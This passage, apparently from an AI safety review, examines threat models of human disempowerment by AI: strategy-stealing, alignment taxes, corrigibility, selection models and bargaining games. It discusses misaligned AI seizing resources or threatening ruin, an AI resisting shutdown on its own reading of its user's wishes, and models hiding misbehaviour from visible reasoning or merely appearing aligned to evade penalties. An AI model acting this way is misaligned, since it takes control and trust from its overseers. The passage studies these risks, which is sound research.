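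Greenblatt also expects people to ask for advice. Before the haulage company's shareholders approved a new way of running it, they could ask an AI whether the change would make them lose control, and vote against it if so. Wanting to keep their own property would be reason enough to do this, even if they had no concern for humanity. If some organisations did escape their owners' control, the rest of the world could use courts and other means against them, and these organisations would probably hold only part of the world's resources. Greenblatt does worry that some people will use AI to take power from others, and he accepts that the result could be extremely unequal, but he claims that at least some humans would stay in control.

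Duvenaud replied that people might understand the danger and still be unable to avoid it. He asked whether collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each party gains more by abandoning it, become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. AI diplomats might end an arms race between neighbouring states. They might also race to make binding threats first, or the state with the weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated deal because it feared a trap. Duvenaud was uncertain, and regarded how difficult it is to coordinate as the main question.

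Another participant in the discussion proposed a model with two teams, each made up of humans and AI. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks its AI for the same thing, provided that the team's humans are sure to stay in charge. The participant predicted that if only the more powerful team survives, it will be team A, and team A's humans will no longer be in power.

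Greenblatt answered that if alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does and still let B's humans decide how that power is finally used. Keeping those humans alive would take a tiny fraction of B's resources, so B would have almost an even chance of winning. He then considered the case where alignment is not solved. In his example, B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and it spends one month on safety work that has a 50 per cent chance of success. B now wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6, and its AI is aligned in half of those cases. Its chance of success is therefore 1/6, a third of what it would have been without the alignment problem. Greenblatt considers this a serious danger, but he attributes it to misaligned AI rather than to gradual disempowerment.

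Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied that companies and governments, rather than private individuals, build and deploy most AI, and that he expects it to serve those organisations' interests. He thinks even presidents and chief executives mostly serve the institutions they appear to direct, and receive money and status in return. He imagined a citizen asking a wise AI for help and learning that the government needed radical reform. The AI would then say it could not advise on how to achieve this, because government-aligned overseers were watching it, and would offer some mental health tips instead.

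Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, asks what would happen if everyone had a personal aligned AI. Companies and states would have AI too, and they could pay for more computation. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but can sometimes outsmart them because they are also human. A cheap personal model would have less chance against the most expensive one a company could run. The company's AI systems could also work closely together, while its customers' systems would each serve a person with different goals. Kulveit thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but people would still need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

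His lawsuit example is more convincing as a warning about inequality than as an argument that all humans would lose power. The company has shareholders, and if its AI serves them, any power the company wins from its customers stays with humans. All humans would lose power only if the AI served the company in a way that no shareholder or director could correct. Kulveit believes that large organisations already work somewhat like this, while Greenblatt thinks that people who hold formal power would notice and object. Neither has much direct evidence. Kulveit reports that his research group tried to study how AI systems of different strengths bargain with one another, but had to cut almost all of the work for lack of funding.

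### Owning capital when labour is worthless

If human work no longer earns anything, people's influence over the economy depends on what they own or what others give them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, argues that ownership would be enough for humanity as a whole. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, people can quickly build more hardware and run more AI workers, and competition among them could push their pay down to roughly the cost of running them. If AI wages stayed high anyway, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to humans.

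The critique accepts that this would concentrate wealth heavily, because few people own much capital. Its author guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* also allows that humanity could become a class of rentiers living off an AI economy, and describes this as perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view.

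Whether owners keep their share also depends on how much they save. In an example from Christiano, which a commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* applied to this debate, a misaligned AI has 1 per cent of the world's resources and devotes all of them to influencing the long-run future, while humans devote only a tenth of theirs. Humans then use 9.9 per cent of the world's resources for this purpose and the AI uses 1 per cent, so the AI ends up with about 9 per cent of the influence.

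Christiano regarded this as a one-time loss, and a simple example shows why. Suppose that humans start with 99 units of wealth and the AI with 1, and that everyone earns the same return. People who own a tenth of human wealth reinvest all their returns, as the AI does, while the rest spend all of theirs. The spenders' share of total wealth shrinks towards zero, but the savers' wealth grows as fast as the AI's, so they continue to have 9.9 times as much as it does. If the savers owned only 1 per cent of human wealth, however, they would start with 0.99 units, and the AI would end up with about half of all wealth. People who already have far more than they can spend are the most able to save all their returns, while an adult with less than $10,000 and no wage could hardly save at all. The wealth that humans keep might therefore belong mainly to the very rich.

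The assumption of equal returns may also fail. In his reply to the critique, Kulveit pointed out that it is hard to hold a representative slice of a radically changing economy, because much of the growth may come from companies that no index fund yet includes. Another participant noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. A third objected that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as humans, so they would favour well-connected investors over other people without giving AI an advantage.

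Duvenaud compares humans to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives, and some own index funds. But their representatives cannot always take part in creating wealth as freely as independent humans do, so they become a small and weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and rent then uses up their money. Duvenaud admits that the story is complicated. It also assumes that the representatives earn less than their competitors, and Greenblatt denies this for AI that is aligned at little cost.

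Ownership also works only while a state enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living. Without wages, everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may have nothing to fall back on if he loses his pension. Kulveit added that income can belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its forerunners collected money that kings could spend, but the present king has almost no say in how the government spends tax revenue.

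A commenter disputed the example because English kings did not lose their powers in a slow, unnoticed drift. Parliament fought Charles I and had him beheaded, James II lost his throne after defying Parliament, and later kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. If AI-run institutions followed the same course, human owners would notice the challenge to their rights, and the outcome would depend on who could win a fight.

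## Whether aligned AI can compete on equal terms

Under premise 2, human owners' AI would be just as effective as misaligned AI in a contest between them if alignment were robust and required few extra resources. The main reason to believe this is that most work is the same whoever benefits from it. Suppose a misaligned AI runs a battery company. It has to find a better electrolyte, rent a factory and undercut its competitors, and none of this depends on how it plans to use the profits. An aligned AI could run the company in the same way. According to Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the only difference would be whose bank account the money went into. Research is similar, since the same experiments lead to the same electrolyte whoever owns the patent.

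The argument is weaker where an AI's goal affects how it can pursue that goal. An AI that works for people has to keep them alive, listen to them and let them spend some of what it earns. A misaligned AI doesn't have to do any of this, and most of the asymmetries below come from that difference.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax might fall before release, if developers spend months on testing, or afterwards, if the system has to wait for a person's approval or avoid risky actions. The aligned battery company might lose a cheap shipment of lithium because its owner was asleep and couldn't approve the purchase before the offer expired, while a misaligned rival would have bought it at once.

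Humans who start with 99 per cent of resources could keep most of their influence despite a heavy tax, if it applied only once. Suppose 99 human groups compete with one misaligned AI that has the same resources as each group, and that final influence is proportional to resources multiplied by effectiveness. If the tax makes every human group 20 per cent less effective, the 99 groups have as much influence as 79.2 untaxed groups, and humans keep almost 99 per cent of the total. If it makes them 90 per cent less effective, they still keep about 91 per cent. They would lose their majority only if the tax reduced their effectiveness by about 99 per cent.

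The tax is more dangerous if it lowers growth every year, because the losses compound. It is also more dangerous if a single encounter decides the contest. An AI that needs an hour to get permission to defend a power grid may lose the grid in that hour, even if humans own many others. The majority could impose the tax on all AI systems, for example by requiring human approval for large transactions, but this would not slow down an AI that operated in secret.

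### Keeping people alive and hard to manipulate

Human fragility would be a problem even if aligning an AI did not make it less competitive. People need food, air and a tolerable climate, and they may need many years to work out what they want. A misaligned AI that needs none of these could release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems that people rely on. Aligned AI would have to spend resources on preventing such attacks, and even the threat of one could give the misaligned side leverage.

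Christiano attributes the problem to how an aligned AI's goal refers to people. Nobody can write down everything a person values, so the AI's goal is something like "do what this person wants". That description is simple only while the person is there to consult. An AI that works for someone therefore has to protect that person as well as itself, whereas an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can keep its whole goal in its own memory.

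The asymmetry could also favour humans, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure of their own. An AI that wrecked the economy might lose the power stations and chip factories it needs. Christiano wasn't sure which side's dependence would be the greater liability. He thought that, as a last resort, aligned AI could put people into storage and revive them later. He considered this workable but almost certainly unnecessary, and expected most people would be very unhappy in a world where it had to be done.

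Manipulation can defeat an aligned AI without physically harming anyone. If an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants", a rival can redirect it by changing what Paul wants. Paul could protect himself by talking to other people only under tightly controlled conditions. Christiano thought people would find this much harder to accept than physical isolation from danger, because it would cut them off from one another. Paul's AI could screen his messages instead, but he would then depend on it for nearly everything he knew, including whether it was still serving him.

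Some ideas are also easier to spread than others. Christiano, who credits Wei Dai with emphasising this problem, imagined that it might be easier to persuade people to adopt a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than subtler values. Its supporters could then gain influence by persuasion in a way that people with subtler values could not copy. He considered this problem more important than fragility because it could matter before AI becomes powerful.

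Christiano called changes in values between generations the most obvious and important way that strategy-stealing has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no clear way to make later generations share them. Christiano isn't very worried about ordinary change of this kind. Our own values came from earlier generations giving way to later ones, so he is inclined to give way to his successors, who may also be wiser. But he would not accept every change brought about by persuasion. If a computer searched through enormous numbers of arguments and found one that could convince people to maximise complexity, he would not conclude that they were right to do so.

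Aligned AI could also help people recognise bad arguments, so better persuasion does not automatically favour misaligned AI. But aligned AI would have to distinguish manipulation from good reasons for changing one's mind, while an attacker only has to find something that persuades people.

### Whether misaligned AIs would unite more easily

Taylor's second theorem can apply when humans compete as separate teams, but only if each team coordinates as effectively as the opposing coalition. Misaligned AIs might be better at coordinating because their goals could be easier to state precisely. If one AI wanted paperclips and another wanted staples, they could agree on a ratio, build a single successor to produce both, and give it everything they owned.

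Two groups of humans would find such a merger harder, because people who are still working out what they want cannot write their final aims into an agreement. They would need some way to decide later who controlled the joint resources, and each would have to guard against being cheated by the other. Christiano, who credits Dai with raising this problem too, worried that misaligned AIs might therefore form one very efficient coalition while humans failed to form 99 equally efficient ones.

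He suggested several remedies. Human groups could hold a lottery for control of their combined resources. If ten groups each held 1 per cent of the world's resources, the winner would control 10 per cent and could act as a single party, while every group's expected share would remain 1 per cent. They could delay the lottery until people had grown wiser, and agree beforehand on limits to what the winner could do. Groups could also work together and divide the proceeds, or let members vote to block certain uses of what they had produced.

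Christiano expected these methods to work well enough to keep the problem small, although many of them depend on people trusting one another or having fairly similar values. A commenter was less confident, citing the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard. The size of the danger also depends on how much a coalition gains from being large. For example, if ten battery companies waste little by operating separately, merging them perfectly would add little value.

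### Spending, saving and scruples

Humans also care about the present. In Christiano's example of unequal saving, the AI invests 1 unit in the long-run future and humans invest 9.9, which raises the AI's share of long-run influence to about 9 per cent. He suggested that the majority might recover some of this loss by taxing savers. If the majority took half of what each side invests and put it into a fund for humanity's long-run use, the AI would keep 0.5 units. Humans would keep 4.95 of their own and gain 5.45 through the fund, so the AI's share would fall to less than 5 per cent. Human savers would pay most of this tax, and it would work only if the government could find the AI's assets and make it pay.

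Dai thought Christiano was too quick to dismiss the original loss. After thinking carefully, people might conclude that they should have cared much more about the long term. In that case they would have lost something valuable by their own standards, and even a single loss could amount to "much of the potential value of the universe".

Dai also wasn't sure that the loss would happen only once, since people's values may change over time. Someone may plan to start saving next year, then put it off again when the time comes. If humans spent nine-tenths of what they had left a second time, their 9.9 units would become 0.99, slightly less than the AI's 1. After a third time, the AI would have about 91 per cent of the total. Christiano's calculation therefore relies on humans not later spending the part they set aside.

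People may also refuse to use certain methods of gaining resources. Dai suggested that the most effective method might involve running programs that suffer, or that a misaligned AI might choose such a method because humans would not copy it. Christiano wasn't sure the second idea was possible. He accepted that strong scruples would probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority could agree to crush anyone who lacked them. He expected most human preferences about the near term to be compatible with gathering and defending resources, though he wasn't confident.

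### Dai and Christiano on corrigibility

An owner who is well defended and saves everything may still give their AI bad orders. An AI is corrigible, in the sense introduced by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Dai argued in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption* that there is a "fundamental tension" between corrigibility and long-term success.

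Suppose an owner orders her AI to sell a chip factory that will be extremely valuable in ten years. An AI that respects her wishes would sell it, while a misaligned AI planning for itself would keep such a factory or buy hers. Dai expected human users to make all kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid, and expected misaligned AI to exploit those mistakes. Users would make some of them because they didn't understand a rival's plan, which would also prevent them from asking their own AI to match it.

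Christiano replied that the short-term wishes he had in mind were broader, such as gaining flexible influence, than "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". An AI given the broader kind of wish could explain why the factory mattered and look for a way to keep it.

Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes. One of its designs was an AI that learned that its user wanted to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, but did not try to pursue very different short-term goals for the sake of the user's long-term values. Dai suspected that the vague term "short-term preferences" let Christiano assume narrow wishes when arguing that an AI was safe and broad ones when arguing that it was competitive.

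Christiano answered that the narrow designs were steps in training, never meant to exceed the abilities of the person overseeing them. Developers would use them to build an AI that learned from an even smarter AI, and the AI they finally deployed would know as much about useful resources as a misaligned one. He admitted that he had used the terms inconsistently in one earlier post. He said the relevant wishes were short-term "preferences-on-reflection", meaning what the user actually prefers for the near future rather than what she says at the moment. He argued that corrigibility makes little sense otherwise, because a user surrounded by superhuman machines may be unable to tell whether she is in control. An AI that keeps her in control therefore can't rely only on her impression.

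Dai thought this made Christiano's corrigibility "completely different" from MIRI's. The original purpose of corrigibility was to ensure that someone could always turn the AI off with a button. An AI that acts on its user's reflective preferences might decide, rightly or wrongly, that she would want it to keep running if she thought it through, and resist being turned off.

Christiano replied that corrigibility and satisfying reflective preferences were separate. He expected people to want corrigible AI on reflection, and an AI that understood them would then be corrigible. If a well-informed AI decided otherwise, he would expect it to be right on average. But he thought developers might still want to enforce corrigibility in every case to protect against error. Dai pointed out that an AI could correctly learn that its user wanted to be able to shut it down, and still misjudge what she would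 want on reflection. It might also model the wrong person, or start out mistaken about her state of mind. Christiano agreed that the AI still had to be trying to do the right thing, and said that failing to ensure this was the main way people were likely to fail.

An AI that follows its owner's reflective preferences has much of the freedom that Dai said an aligned AI needs to compete, but the owner's control then depends on the AI's judgement of what she really wants. An off switch that always works would restore some of that control but make the AI less competitive. If she rarely used the switch, the disadvantage might be small, and she could let the AI plan freely the rest of the time. The disadvantage would be much larger if a rival could manipulate her into pressing the switch at the wrong moment.

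### Hubinger's test for compatibility

An AI can follow every instruction faithfully and still be much better at some tasks than others. Hubinger (2020), in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, describes an AI aligned with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to do well. Profit is easier to measure, so the AI might become far better at increasing it than at serving his other values. Pichai might then give the AI a lot of power to make money without realising that those other values would lose out. He might also have little choice if competing companies were using similar systems.

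Hubinger's definition starts with a measure of how well an AI pursues a goal. Imagine ranking all possible policies by how well they serve the goal, with simpler policies counting for more. Let *q* be the smallest top fraction of the ranking from which a random choice would do at least as well as the AI. The AI's optimisation power, in bits, is

−log₂ *q*.

An AI that matches a random choice from the top eighth has 3 bits, and one that matches a random choice from the top thousandth has about 10. Since the measure uses rank, we can use it to compare easy and difficult goals. Preventing all disease is harder than sorting a list, but an AI could be equally far up the ranking for both.

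A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if it produces AI with about the same optimisation power for every goal in a chosen set, meaning that the standard deviation across those goals is small. Pichai's AI would fail this test badly if it had 20 bits of optimisation power for profit and 5 for the state of the world. It would then do as well as a policy from about the top one in a million for profit, but only from the top one in 32 for the state of the world. Hubinger proposed that the set contain the values people might actually want AI to pursue.

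He had earlier called a similar property value-neutrality. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* proposes splitting a model into an objective and a procedure for pursuing objectives. Developers could then check separately that the objective was acceptable and that the procedure did not favour some values over others.

Christiano's assumption compares groups competing in the world, whereas Hubinger's definition describes a single AI system or training method. The definition can therefore apply even if one AI system dominates, or if nearly everyone uses copies of the same one. However, it does not measure overall ability or directly compare the AI with a misaligned rival. An AI that was equally poor at everything people wanted would meet the definition. To compete on equal terms, humans would also need their AI to be as good at gaining flexible influence as the rival is at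 pursuing its own goal, which may not be in Hubinger's set.

The measure also has technical problems. If many policies achieve the best possible result, the smallest fraction may be undefined. One commenter pointed out that a program must contain a description of its goal, so a complicated goal can make one program look more powerful than another that searches equally well. Hubinger agreed to correct for the length of the goal's description. Another commenter noted that a very complicated policy could count as simple if a short description of some simple universe happened to specify it. These problems make the definition hard to apply, but they do not affect the point of the Pichai example.

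### What happens when AI no longer needs people

The asymmetries so far concern AI that remains aligned while it competes. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether competition would preserve alignment. Their mathematical model treats AI systems as a population evolving by natural selection. A lineage is a group of AI instances that share a policy, such as a family of models, and it grows by earning resources and using them to create more instances. Each instance either uses some of its resources to provide a service to humans or uses all of them to create more instances. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed, whatever the AI's internal goals.

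Self-directed AI instances multiply faster than aligned ones in normal times, but a software fault, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown may hit a whole lineage at once. If humans then help aligned instances recover and leave the others, having some aligned instances protects a lineage, so alignment can survive. If this help never reaches self-directed instances by mistake, a lineage that is entirely self-directed and cannot restore itself dies out at the first shock, while a mixed lineage survives.

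Let *p* be the chance of a shock in each cycle of training and deployment, and *c* the fraction of resources that helping humans costs. An aligned instance receives human help with probability *s*, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *r* = 2*s* − 1 measures how much human help favours alignment. Let *k* be the AI's capacity to restore itself divided by the humans' capacity to restore it. If humans help only after shocks, selection favours an aligned share of

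*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*k*/*r*,

with any result below zero counting as zero and any result above one as one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third subtracts the AI's ability to recover alone. With a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a 10 per cent cost of helping humans, the formula gives these results:

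| Accuracy of human targeting (*s*) | AI's restoration capacity relative to humans' (*k*) | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | about 8% |
| 85% | 0 | none |
| 100% | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 100% | 0.21 | none |
| 90% | 0.1 | none |

Alignment can therefore disappear long before AI can restore itself as well as humans can restore it. Lo and Zhao describe two ways this could happen. A lineage could put resources into its own recovery, and once insuring itself this way takes fewer resources than helping humans, selection abruptly switches from favoring help to favoring self-recovery. Alternatively, even if its technology has not improved, the AI population could outgrow the help humans can provide, so that each instance receives less.

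Humans might also stop targeting their help. Checking how AI behaves takes effort, and people who don't check can share the benefits. In the model, people who check eventually disappear unless they receive enough extra benefit themselves. This part of the model divides people into two inherited types and leaves out governments, which could pay for the checking through taxes.

Direct control also has problems. Lo and Zhao consider penalising AI that humans judge to be self-directed by reducing how much it can replicate. In one example, where humans misjudge one instance in ten, AI that really complies does best only if the penalty cuts an instance's replication by between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty leaves self-directed AI with the advantage, while a stronger one favours AI that merely appears aligned, because AI that really complies is still sometimes misjudged and penalised.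 As a precedent for this evasion, they cite Baker and colleagues, who found in 2025 that reasoning models under strong pressure learned to keep misbehaviour out of their visible reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

Alignment established by such penalties can fade quickly once humans lose control of which AI systems replicate. Suppose helping humans uses 5 per cent of an aligned AI's resources per cycle, 50 cycles fit into a human generation, shocks are rare, and humans no longer favour aligned AI. The ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances then falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value within one generation.

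The model also distinguishes between some alignment and enough alignment for humans to survive. It assumes that AI's aligned activity helps the human population grow and its self-directed activity harms it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more numerous. AI that cannot recover without people cannot drive them to extinction, because its own numbers collapse as theirs fall, but AI that can recover alone has no such limit. In 1,000 simulations where AI could recover alone, all with the same starting point but different random shocks, alignment reached the level humans needed within ten human generations in only 52 per cent.

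These figures are illustrations, as Lo and Zhao say the quantities in their model are difficult to estimate and its thresholds are not forecasts. They assume that instances of a lineage act independently. When they study how the human and AI populations change together, they also generally assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours, although they calculate that the adjustment could take many human generations. The model does not cover the possibility that capable AI anticipates selection and responds deliberately.

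Humans could reverse the main result by rewarding aligned instances in normal times. If the reward multiplied by *r* is at least as large as what an instance loses by helping, selection favours complete alignment even when AI can restore itself. If helping takes 10 per cent of what an instance normally earns and accuracy is 90 per cent, the reward would have to be worth 12.5 per cent of those earnings. Humans would have to keep providing rewards as the AI population grew, so they would need to keep control of a substantial share of the resources AI wants. Reducing the loss from helping would also favour alignment. If the loss were no greater than the chance of a shock, perfectly targeted help would sustain complete alignment, as long as AI could not recover alone.

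Selection also can't favor self-directed AI unless such AI exists. If none existed when human control ended and none arose later, the population would end up no worse than its least aligned members. Robust alignment would matter most here, because it would have to survive every later round of training and copying.

The model also leaves out an option central to Christiano's argument. His aligned AI could reinvest everything it earned for decades, growing as fast as a misaligned one, and let its owners decide later how to use the proceeds. In Lo and Zhao's model, that AI would count as self-directed during those decades because it was not yet serving anyone. Reinvesting would avoid the cost that drives the erosion, but the owners would have to trust that the AI, and every successor it built, would still hand over the proceeds when they asked.

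## Threats, risk-taking and bargains between humans and AI

Taylor's theorem covers contests over a fixed total, where one side can gain only what the other loses. Humans and AI might not be in such a contest, since a war could leave both worse off and trade could leave both better off. A majority may then be unable to protect itself by copying its opponents, though it may have better options than copying.

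Wei Dai explored the first possibility in an online exchange with Ryan Greenblatt and others, probably in April 2026. He wanted to show that strategy-stealing can fail even when both sides care only about outcomes.

### The button game

In Dai's example, at most one of two players, A and B, can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both players, surrender, which makes B the winner, or pass the button to B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

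To solve the game, start with B's decision. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B would press. A can predict this when it makes its own choice:

| A's choice | What follows | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins with probability 60% | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses and wins with probability 60% | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Surrender | B wins for certain | 2 |

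A surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button. A would prefer an even chance for each player, which is worth 2.5 to A, but it cannot get B to pass. Letting A move last would not help, because A would then pass rather than press, and B, with nothing to fear, would press at once.

A gives in because it cares more about avoiding ruin. It must also find B's victory tolerable, since it would press if it valued that victory at less than 1.8. The game therefore fits people who think life under a misaligned AI would be much better than extinction. People who thought the two equally bad would have no reason to surrender.

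### A race to settle space

Dai's second game has two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each can burn part of what it owns to claim more of the second galaxy, for instance by launching more ships. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A ends up with

(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The first part is what A has left, and the second is its share of the new galaxy. Suppose both burn 0.1. A could burn another 0.01 to raise its share of the new galaxy from 0.5 to about 0.524, gaining more than twice the extra amount it burns. B can do the same, so the race escalates until each burns 0.25, when burning more would use up at least as much as it gains. Each player keeps 0.25 of the first galaxy and wins half of the second, ending with 0.75. If they had split the new galaxy without racing, each would have had 1.

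The players match each other perfectly and remain equal, but together they destroy a quarter of everything. The waste grows with the number of competitors. With a hundred equal players, as in Christiano's original example, by the same calculation they would burn 99 per cent of the first galaxy. If 99 of them were human, humans would keep 99 per cent of what remained, but about half of the total would have been destroyed. The human groups could avoid much of this waste by agreeing not to race one another.

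Greenblatt replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the contest would be mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about the long-run future. This is because such people care mostly about long-run resources, and the total amount of those resources hardly changes. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. He also accepted that people might have to isolate themselves for protection, as Christiano had suggested.

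He doubted that a race would use up much of the available resources. As he understood it, a tiny fraction would be enough to send out enormous numbers of probes at close to the greatest possible speed, so using more would achieve little. He said he had not looked into this seriously and might be completely wrong. Dai answered that the energy a probe needs rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light, and that it also needs fuel to slow down. Another participant objected that beyond a certain speed, going slightly faster saves almost no time. Dai accepted that his argument about speed was inconclusive, but thought racers could still gain by sending more ships, including warships. If colonists could travel only short distances between galaxies, they would face the same temptation to race at each new colony.

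Greenblatt also expected the parties to negotiate fairly easily, because he thought few of them would want to grab resources as fast as possible at any cost. Dai replied that strategy-stealing can fail even when negotiation is easy. In the button game, nobody takes a risk, and neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The cautious player still does badly because only its opponent can credibly threaten ruin.

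One participant agreed with Dai that people often cite strategy-stealing as if it were a theorem, although Christiano had presented it hesitantly. Another thought people used it more carefully. In their experience, people ask for a specific reason why the assumption fails in a given situation, then try to estimate how much that reason matters. This participant counted only two of Christiano's eleven failures as coming from a total that can change. The assumption can serve as a checklist even if Dai is right, but anyone who uses it that way cannot also cite Taylor's theorem as proof that humans would keep their share.

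### Threats from a side with little to lose

Christiano had anticipated much of Dai's objection. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, he doubted that powerful agents would each take a share of the universe and do as they liked with it. They might trade, care about what others did with their shares, or threaten a destructive conflict. He imagined a world in which 99 per cent of agents hold one set of values and 1 per cent hold another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority cannot copy this strategy.

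The majority could also make a threat, but it would be a bad gamble. Suppose each side values only its own share, and always destroys the world if the other refuses its demand. The minority risks 1 per cent of the world for a chance of 50 per cent, so its threat is worth making if the majority is more than 2 per cent likely to give in. A majority that demanded the last 1 per cent would risk 99 per cent to gain it, and would need to be more than 99 per cent sure that the minority would give in. Christiano had no strong view about how serious this problem was, but could imagine it being a big deal.

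Christiano was less worried about recklessness. Agents that don't care whether the world survives could use productive but dangerous technologies that cautious agents avoid. They could also make commitments that strengthen their bargaining position but might end up sacrificing part of the universe. Christiano thought it was much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone than might do so by accident, but he didn't think the difference was large enough to make accidents the greater danger. He noted that this depends on technology and could change.

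In the button game, B wins the whole prize because it is willing to run a 40 per cent risk of ruin, even though it never runs that risk. Comparing deliberate destruction with accidents leaves out this kind of advantage, so counting the disasters that reckless agents cause would miss some of what they gain.

A misaligned AI would not always be the reckless side. If it wants to fill the universe with paperclips and expects to succeed, it would lose a great deal if the world were ruined. An AI that expects people to shut it down or retrain it has much less to lose, so it could make the minority's threat while risking little.

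### Barnett's case for peaceful trade

An AI with good prospects might prefer to avoid conflict. Matthew Barnett, who wrote *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argued in an online debate that AI systems able to grow rich by trade would have little reason to revolt. They could become far richer than humans by selling their labour lawfully, and seizing what humans still owned would add expense and risk.

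Barnett pointed out that humans' weakness would make them easy to defeat, but would also mean they posed no threat to AI's position. He compared the case for attacking them to the claim that Jeff Bezos should steal from a minimum-wage worker because the worker threatens his power.

AI systems would also want laws to protect them from one another. If they robbed humans, each might worry about being next, especially since newer models would eventually make it obsolete. Barnett thinks a similar worry helps explain why societies don't confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80. He therefore expects that humans could live on capital and pensions after their labour had lost its value.

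One opponent predicted that AI systems would obey the law only while they had to, gathering trust and power until they could break it safely. They would then have little reason to leave most resources with humans when they could share everything among themselves. Barnett doubted that AI systems would unite against all humans. Another participant answered that they might not need to, because humans would have almost nothing to offer once the raw materials in their cities were worth more than their labour. This participant had the impression that weak groups holding valuable resources had historically fared badly, even when the stronger group was politically divided.

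Barnett allowed that his argument might not hold for an agent vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined. It therefore works best when many AI systems gain power together, and offers little reassurance about the sudden advantage in premise 4. It is also an argument against violence and theft, and doesn't rule out AIs overtaking humans peacefully. One critic, who cared mostly about who would control the resources of space, thought a peaceful overtaking could be about as bad as a violent takeover.

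### Thompson's reasons for a superintelligence to hold back

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers an AI far stronger than any human government. The AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips, but humans own the zinc. Thompson begins with a weaker AI that humans can punish for stealing, perhaps by fining it or limiting its electricity. They will punish it if doing so harms them less than the theft would. The weaker AI expects this, so it buys the zinc instead.

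Thompson then supposes that humans cannot punish the AI but can move some of their production to a rival AI's territory. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything this year, *T* what it gets each year by taking a moderate amount, and *s* what it gets each year after people have left. Let δ be what a unit received next year is worth to it today, compared with a unit received now. The AI takes the moderate amount if

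δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, δ must be at least 70/90, or about 0.78. An AI that cares at least this much about next year's zinc will hold back so that people stay.

The same condition applies when people have nowhere to go, because those who lose everything have less reason to keep mining. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why a secure ruler might tax his subjects moderately instead of ruining them. A ruler who expects to take a share of everything they produce benefits when they produce more.

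In Thompson's bleakest case, which he based on a model of trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans can respond by mining just enough zinc for themselves until the AI pays in advance. A sufficiently patient AI pays, because it would rather have the zinc later than ignore humans and look elsewhere. An impatient AI ignores the humans, who then live at subsistence level.

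Thompson concludes that full confiscation happens only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it could make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed building AI with short-term goals so that it has less reason to seek power, but Thompson warns that such an AI might find theft more attractive.

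However, avoiding the worst outcome is a low standard. Thompson's analysis also covers an AI that enslaves people and gives them healthcare and education to raise their output. The analysis depends on people producing something the AI could not get more efficiently from the same land and energy. If people yielded 30 units of zinc a year to the AI and robots on the same land would yield 60, the AI would have a reason to replace the people. Its patience would then make replacement more likely, because it would be more willing to accept large losses now for higher output later.

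Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect of its work. He suggests that people could offer it something in return for doing less harm. They would need to have something it wanted, which becomes less likely as the AI becomes more self-sufficient.

### Mohseni's condition for a deal that benefits humans

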